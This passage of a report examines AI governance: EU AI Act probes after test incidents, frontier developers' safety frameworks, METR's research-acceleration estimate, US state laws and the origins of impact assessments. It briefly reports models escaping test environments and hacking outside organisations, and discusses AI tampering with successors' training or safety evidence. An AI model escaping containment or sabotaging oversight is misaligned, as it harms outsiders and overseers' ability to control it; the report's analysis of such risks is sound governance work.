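Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

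On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a finding against either company.

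### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to testing. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Article 2(8) also puts such models outside the Act's scope. If a model isn't legally a general-purpose AI model yet, its developer can't have broken the duties that apply to such models.

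The wording of Article 55, however, suggests that the law applies before a model is released. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the law did not apply before release. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that lawmakers wanted some supervision at that stage. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

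One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read them as imposing the duty when a company releases a model, but requiring the assessment to include the risks of its development. On this reading, a company that tested a dangerous model and never released it would have no duty under Article 55. That would be a serious gap, because a model can attack outsiders from inside a company, as happened in both incidents. The case for exemption would be much weaker if the tested model was a version of one already on sale in the EU, since the exemption covers only the time before a model enters the market.

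OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable, and to use isolated test environments to stop models from escaping. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, though it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the question may stay open until the Commission fines a company over an internal test and the company appeals.

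## How do AI developers' own safety frameworks assess risk?

Several companies that signed the Code of Practice wrote safety frameworks long before it appeared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. The frameworks cover only very severe harms, and each company chooses which harms to include, how to test for them and what to do about the results.

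### From a capability to a decision

Developers' safety frameworks all follow roughly the same procedure. The developer names a dangerous capability, describes how it could lead to a catastrophe, and sets a threshold. It then tests its models, adds safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, and records its decision.

Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, so an AI model that supplied that expertise could remove the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new weapons, when a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's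 few hundred leading specialists.

Evaluators cannot test the lower threshold directly, because that would mean letting volunteers try to make a weapon. They use substitutes, such as exam questions, or trials in which some novices plan a harmless laboratory task with the model and others plan it with only the internet. In a hypothetical trial, 30 percent of the novices with the model might produce a workable plan, compared with 12 percent of those without it. The evaluators would still have to decide whether 18 percentage points is "significant" help, because the threshold does not specify a number, and whether a workable plan would lead to success in a laboratory.

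Such tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at showing that it is above one. If novices do no better with the model than without it, the developer can fairly conclude that it is below the threshold. If they do better, the result is ambiguous, and developers have sometimes treated ambiguity as a reason to act. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, in August 2026.

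The safeguards depend on the threat. For threats involving weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security measures to prevent theft of the model.

Developers also need a safety margin, as they do under the Code. The 2023 version of Anthropic's framework set the margin at a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure.

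In a safety framework, unlike in Canada's combined score, a single capability triggers the safeguards, however harmless the model is in every other respect.

### Three current frameworks

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, but the company still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

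| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research, as one area |
| **Thresholds** | Two for weapons, one for each other risk | "High" and "Critical" for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for each area |
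| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| **If a model reaches a threshold** | Anthropic applies its planned safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | DeepMind applies a mitigation plan |

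A *misaligned* system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment risk concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic's main near-term worry is that AI systems used inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about those successors' safety.

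The lists differ on important risks. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although its models have hacked outside organizations. DeepMind still covers manipulation, while OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring that a danger be measurable makes for cleaner tests, but it excludes harms that nobody knows how to measure, a drawback that Watkins and colleagues also found in older assessments.

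At all three companies, the decision-makers work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each *Risk Report*, which the company publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, calls the section thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgment.

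OpenAI has the strictest written rule, a commitment to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. But the finding about Astra did not keep the model off the market for long, since customers were using GPT-6 Astra by the fall. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

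### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and withdrew this promise as a general rule.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help develop new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, which is to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

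Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, but any leading developer could make it, and it is strongest when competition is fierce, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it made the change.

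Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A close race between companies with uneven safeguards fits neither case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but doesn't promise one.

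### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI that speeds up its own development could bring other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. All three companies therefore cover research automation, but they set different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that helps produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so a speed-up could cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

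One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic's models are not close to this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision.

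The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
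- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with 3 times as much computation as the year before and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year, because each normal year's gains multiply those of the year before.

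Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It also conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

#### METR's estimate

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the evidence suggested its AI R&D had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR staff then spent 11 weeks examining the question, with access to Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

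The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

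Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the difference, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Since the policy requires a doubling by both comparisons, METR's central figures would leave Anthropic just short of the threshold. This rough calculation treats the 80 percent as exact, although METR does not.

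Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded that it had. She compared the pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. METR calculated that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Most of the relevant researchers at both Anthropic and METR leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

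#### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic announced its conclusion in an investor filing for its planned sale of shares, and Zinner traces the changes across three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

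One day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A threshold that counts expectations also lets a company apply safeguards sooner than if it waited for proof from benchmark scores, which arrive after the research that produced them.

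The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected or when. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

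#### What followed

Under the policy, meeting this threshold does not stop research. It calls for a set of measures that Anthropic had already planned:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of critical development work, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models
- systematic tests of Claude's behavior, including study of its internal workings
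- internal testers who find more ways around the safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them
- Risk Reports on the progress of all this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic completed one of these goals, for internal testing, before it announced that it had met the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of its public reward programs. The goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison covered only those for biological weapons. On the other goals, Anthropic said in November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

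The policy's wording leaves it uncertain whether Anthropic must seek outside review. The policy requires a review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic based its decision on expected progress and has not said that any existing model crosses that threshold. The next report is due by February 2027.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the pause would last six weeks and could be extended in January. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and it planned to try waiting two weeks before using a new model to train others. These steps could slow automated research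 a little, but Amodei said the company paused releases because its classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models and because a model might take unauthorized actions such as hacking. The pause was therefore a voluntary decision of the kind the policy allows, not a consequence of the research threshold.

### From company policy to state law

US states have made parts of these frameworks compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

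Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests for them, applies safeguards, and reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. California's rules therefore cover extensive internal use, while it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act does.

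The law sets no limit on how capable a model may be before its developer must withhold it. Each company still sets its own thresholds, but California can now fine it for ignoring them. This gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic handles requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code, and left practices that go beyond the law in its older framework.

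A separate document can also be legitimate, because definitions of catastrophic risk differ. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. A company that tested only for catastrophes under its own definition could miss one that meets California's.

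New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and far below the EU's maximum.

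Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two, but from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in a state law. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it harder to judge whether the thresholds were sensible, because companies don't agree on them.

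At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

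According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord also encourages companies to embed outside evaluators. Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass a law that includes risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. None of the three state laws limits the speed of research, so they require a company that doubles its pace to do no more than follow its own plan.

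## What was carried over in structure, and was it borrowed?

Critics of police software, Canadian officials, EU legislators and AI companies all settled on similar procedures, in which the organization responsible for a system studies it, writes up the results and repeats the study later. This similarity has three possible explanations. The newer instruments may have borrowed from the older ones, which a citation or acknowledgment would document. Both sets of instruments may derive from a common source, such as environmental law. Or people with similar problems may have found similar solutions independently.

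### Seven features side by side

In the table, Anthropic's policy represents the developers' safety frameworks because it is the oldest of them.

| Feature | AI Now proposal | Canada's questionnaire | Article 27 | Code of Practice | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Before the agency decides to use a system | In the design phase and again before launch | Before first use | During development and before release | When it releases a much more capable model |
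| Self-assessment | By the agency | By the department | By the deployer | By the provider | By the developer |
| Tiers that trigger duties | None | Four levels, which the government defines | None within the article | Tiers that the provider defines | Thresholds that the company defines |
| Mitigation, then reassessment | A plan to address harms, with no second assessment before use | Mitigation can lower the score, and a second assessment precedes launch | Measures for when a risk materializes, with no second assessment | Repeated until the risks are acceptable | Safeguards, then a judgment about the remaining risk |
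| Standard report | Public disclosures in a fixed order | A published questionnaire | A template for the authority | A Model Report for the AI Office | A Risk Report, published with redactions |
| Outside review | Researchers, after deployment | Peer review from Level II upward | None | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Compulsory only in some cases |
| Renewal | For example, every two years | On the department's own schedule and after changes | After changes | After changes, and every six months for the most capable models | Every three to six months |

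"Before release" refers to different moments. AI Now's assessment comes before an agency signs a contract, while the agency can still decline. A provider under the Code completes its full assessment after it has paid for the training. Anthropic now issues its main document, the Risk Report, on a regular schedule, and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it uses a model only internally, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Employees could therefore be using the model before the public learns of those risks.

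All five instruments rely on self-assessment, but the assessors lack different kinds of knowledge. The welfare office knows its claimants but may know little about how the vendor built the software. A model provider knows how it trained its model but can't foresee everything that millions of customers will do with it.

### Tiers for a use and tiers for a model

Suppose two Canadian departments use the same language model. One uses it to summarize camping permit applications, and the other to recommend who should lose a disability benefit. The questionnaire would probably give the second system a higher impact level, because its questions cover the effects of each decision. A developer's framework would put the model in the same tier for both uses.

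If the benefits department replaced the language model with a simple statistical program, the Canadian level might not change, since claimants would have just as much to lose. No frontier framework would cover the program. Readers can therefore infer little about what software can do from its Canadian level, or about what happens to a particular claimant from a model's frontier tier.

The Code takes some account of the setting in which people use a model. Its list of possible sources of risk, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, includes the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of that setting. A provider may also add estimates of risk to its tiers, but it must define the tiers in terms of capabilities.

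Article 27 of the AI Act has no tiers of its own. The Act sorts systems by risk earlier, and every deployer that must do an assessment then covers the same six elements. AI Now's proposal has only one boundary, the agency's definition of an automated decision system.

### When the assessor doesn't know

Canada's tool and the Code treat uncertainty in opposite ways. In the hypothetical examples, the welfare software dropped a level when its vendor refused to answer questions, while the Code's safety margin put the provider's model in a stricter tier.

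The Code relies partly on the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious danger shouldn't be ignored because the evidence for it is incomplete. Signatories recognize the principle's importance where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment, and agree to consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Anthropic took a similar approach in its own policy in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so that a missing answer counts against the model.

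The contrast has a practical reason. A Canadian impact level mainly determines how much paperwork and review a project needs, and a department can correct a mistake at the next assessment, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. But a family that wrongly loses its income may not recover quickly either, so this reason doesn't fully justify giving unknown risks the lowest score.

### Which instruments can stop a system?

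Under the Code, a signatory may not proceed while a model's systemic risks are unacceptable. None of the three older instruments in the table has such a limit, although the European Parliament's draft of Article 27 contained something close to one.

AI Now's challenge period could also stop a system, but only if somebody complained and an oversight body or court agreed. Reisman and colleagues also mention a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, that requires the elected Board of Supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before officials use it. The board can refuse, but the law as they describe it does not set in advance how much risk is too much. Under the GDPR, which requires one of the older forms of assessment, data protection authorities can use their enforcement powers after a consultation, but they too decide case by case.

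The closest precedent for the Code's rule is Anthropic's promise to pause in its first framework (Anthropic, 2023). In May 2025, two months before the Code appeared, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic has since withdrawn the promise as a general rule. But because it signed the Code, a version of the promise still applies to models it offers in the EU, although Anthropic itself decides which risks are acceptable. The company's reasoning for its pause in November 2026 was similar to the reasoning behind the original promise.

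### Whom do the documents credit?

Reisman and colleagues credit the four older forms of assessment as sources for AI Now's proposal. They acknowledge that environmental impact statements have not ended environmental damage, but cite evidence that the statements made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. They hope that regular assessment will change public agencies' habits in a similar way.

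Article 27 also explicitly links its assessment to the data protection impact assessment, since it sets out how deployers can reuse parts of one. The evidence that Canada's questionnaire was borrowed from AI Now's proposal is circumstantial. The two share a name, and Canada's directive took effect a year after AI Now's report, but the proposal contains nothing like the questionnaire's points and levels.

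The documents on frontier models credit other sources. The Code's final text refers to a report by the research organization RAND on securing AI models and to an international network of government AI safety institutes. It says its four specified risks take account of "international approaches". It does not mention algorithmic impact assessments, and Anthropic's 2026 policy does not mention impact assessments of any kind.

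A missing citation is weak evidence against borrowing by itself, because laws and company policies seldom cite the sources of their ideas. An acknowledgment would be more likely to appear in the Code's drafts, the AI Act's preparatory papers or the drafters' recollections. Resemblance is also weak evidence of borrowing, because Watkins and colleagues found that the contents of an algorithmic impact assessment remained under-specified, so almost any study of software in advance would look somewhat like one.

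The newer instruments' omissions are better evidence of whether their structure was borrowed. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) compares assessments in several fields and warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". It argues that people who experience harm should be able to contest how an organization measures it. Developers' frameworks consist largely of self-assessment and technical tests, and they give affected people no right to challenge the results. The Code lists community consultations, but only as one of several optional ways to gather information. If the drafters had copied an algorithmic impact assessment, they would probably have kept more of the public's role, or at least explained its absence.

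Some scholars worked on both kinds of assessment. In 2018, Reisman and colleagues cited the law scholar Lilian Edwards on data protection impact assessments. Edwards later co-wrote *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which criticizes the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. This work is evidence of contact between the two fields, but not evidence that anyone used the older method in drafting the Code.

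#### From company policies to the Code

The best-documented borrowing was among people working on frontier AI. Anthropic's 2023 policy follows an approach that the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, were developing. It also credits policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US without naming them. At the time, the European Parliament's draft AI Act included a fundamental-rights impact assessment, so an indirect connection is possible. But that assessment applied to deployers of high-risk systems and would have helped little in setting a threshold for biological weapons.

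Anthropic (2026), on its page about the policy's history, says that it aimed to offer an example from which others might draw inspiration. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tries to spread the practice by asking them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in it. This is his own account, and he has an interest in showing that his company influences others.

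GovAI writes that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The claim is most plausible for the state laws, which require companies to publish such frameworks. In the EU, it fits the Code better than the Act itself, because the Code requires a safety framework and capability tiers, neither of which Article 55 of the Act mentions. The Code's drafters also say they took several rounds of feedback from providers and others, which gave the companies a direct way to pass on their methods.

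### Biosafety levels and safety cases

Anthropic modeled the tiers in its 2023 policy "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which set rules for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Each of the four biosafety levels adds precautions to those of the level below, and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels worked the same way. A chess program belonged to the first level, and Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, belonged to the second. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

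The policy also distinguished between the danger of using a model and the danger of merely possessing one, since someone might steal it or it might escape. It called the measures against the second danger "containment", a standard term in biosafety. Anthropic acknowledged its source for these tiers and probably borrowed some of the vocabulary too.

Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness in the analogy, which is that biosafety officers can assign a level to a known pathogen, while the higher AI levels concerned systems that nobody had built. It initially promised to define each new level before training models of the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, and in 2026 it stopped listing the controls for future levels because it had found such lists too rigid.

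It now calls for an argument that a model is safe enough, an approach closer to safety engineering. According to the changelog, "safety case methodologies" inspired the 2024 version's process for judging safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form. Its chapter on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, several of which have supporting claims of their own. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

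This structure lets a critic attack a particular step, which is harder with a total such as Canada's 92 points. But two companies can organize their arguments so differently that nobody can compare them, whereas Canada's departments all answer the same questions.

### Risk management and product safety

The Code's procedure follows an older sequence even more closely, that of ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of all kinds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages based on this standard. The table compares these stages with the Code and the general procedure for impact assessments.

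| Stage in risk management | Step in the Code | Nearest step in an impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: set the scope and decide how much risk is acceptable | Write a framework with tiers and acceptance criteria | Screening and scoping, usually without a limit on risk |
| Identification: find the sources of risk and possible events | List the systemic risks and write scenarios | Scoping |
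| Analysis: estimate the likelihood and consequences | Test the model and estimate each risk | Predict the effects of the plan and its alternatives |
| Evaluation: compare the result with the criteria | Determine whether the risks are acceptable | Weigh the report and public comments, then decide |
| Mitigation: reduce the risk until it is acceptable | Add safeguards and assess the model again | Propose mitigation before the decision |

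Risk management and environmental impact assessment both identify, study and reduce problems, but they differ in when someone decides how much risk is acceptable. In risk management, the organization sets its criteria first, then compares its risk estimate with them. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and reassesses. In environmental assessment, assessors describe the effects and propose mitigation before an official decides, often without a fixed limit. The Code follows the risk management order, including the repeated assessment. This feature therefore more plausibly came from risk management than from algorithmic impact assessment, although the Code doesn't cite ISO 31000, a risk management standard, and says only that signatories may be able to rely on international standards.

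The Code's idea of risk comes from product safety. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in product standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The AI Act, which has roots in product safety regulation, uses the same two factors. A provider therefore can't offset a possible epidemic against its expected profits as if both were effects on its objectives.

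Ziosi and colleagues also find that new safety practices for frontier AI don't fully match established risk management and may undermine it. For example, the older standards begin with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, but most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Assessments that start from a model's capabilities avoid part of this problem, but they provide less information about who might be harmed and where.

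Research on methods has borrowed more deliberately from other industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite two proposals that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation, one for identifying and analyzing risks and one for managing the whole process. Both concern how companies should assess risk, so they don't show where the companies' existing frameworks came from.

The Code's rules on staff responsibilities probably derive from corporate practice too. The Code presumes that a provider has divided responsibility properly if a board committee oversees systemic risk, the executives who run research or products manage it, and an executive without such duties monitors their work. Internal auditors then check the whole arrangement. Banks use a similar division, known as the three lines model, so that the people who take risks are not the only ones who judge those risks. Canada's directive contains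 no such division.

### From bank failures to AI models

The term "systemic risk" came to AI law from finance. During the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks triggered failures across the financial system. According to Hacker and colleagues, economists formalized the concept in the 1980s and 1990s, and it entered policy in 1990 with the Lamfalussy Report, a study by central banks. In 2010, after the financial crisis, EU law defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

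The AI Act keeps two parts of this idea. A systemic risk must be able to spread at scale, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market. However, Hacker and colleagues suggest that the market test may instead reflect the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonize rules for its internal market.

The meaning of systemic risk changed in an important way. Financial regulators worry about connections between institutions, any one of which might be harmless by itself, whereas the AI Act covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the Code, chain reactions are one characteristic that can contribute to a finding of systemic risk, but they are not required. Hacker and colleagues object that this approach contradicts decades of research in which interactions matter more than the properties of single components.

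Suppose that welfare offices in 20 cities use software built on the same modest language model. One morning, a faulty update makes the software in every office reject claims from people in shared housing, and appeals overwhelm the courts. A financial regulator would recognize the pattern of many institutions depending on one component. But the damage would probably fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk because a weak model caused it. Each city's assessment under Article 27 would cover only its own claimants, so both kinds of assessment could miss the danger that the cities share.

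The Act's wording allows other readings. Hacker and colleagues consider one in which a risk is "specific" to advanced models if those models can cause it, even if weaker models can too. They would prefer this reading, which could include large-scale discrimination, but conclude that the law supports a narrower one, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

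### The Digital Services Act as a bridge

Before the AI Act, the EU had already used the financial term in a law about rights. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, covers online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles set out a cycle of assessment:

- Article 34 requires the company to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
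- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 36 lets the European Commission require further assessment and action in a crisis.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense.

The law lists four groups of systemic risks in Article 34 but doesn't define the term. The groups are: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence, public health and children. The company must consider how the design of its service contributes to these risks. A video platform, for instance, would study whether its recommendation software leads teenagers from diet tips to videos that encourage eating disorders. It might then change what the software optimizes for and measure the effect.

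In substance, this is close to an algorithmic impact assessment of a private company, because it starts from software in use and considers its effects on people and their rights. But a similar subject does not show that EU legislators took the method from AI Now or Canada. They had a nearer model in the GDPR's data protection impact assessment.

The connection from the Digital Services Act to the AI Act is much better documented. The older law refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk repeats the phrase with "reasonably" added. Recital 118 of the AI Act also refers directly to the older law when it discusses AI models built into very large platforms and search engines. A company that already manages their risks under the Digital Services Act can presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless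 significant systemic risks appear that the older law doesn't cover. Accepting one assessment in place of the other suggests that legislators thought the two were related.

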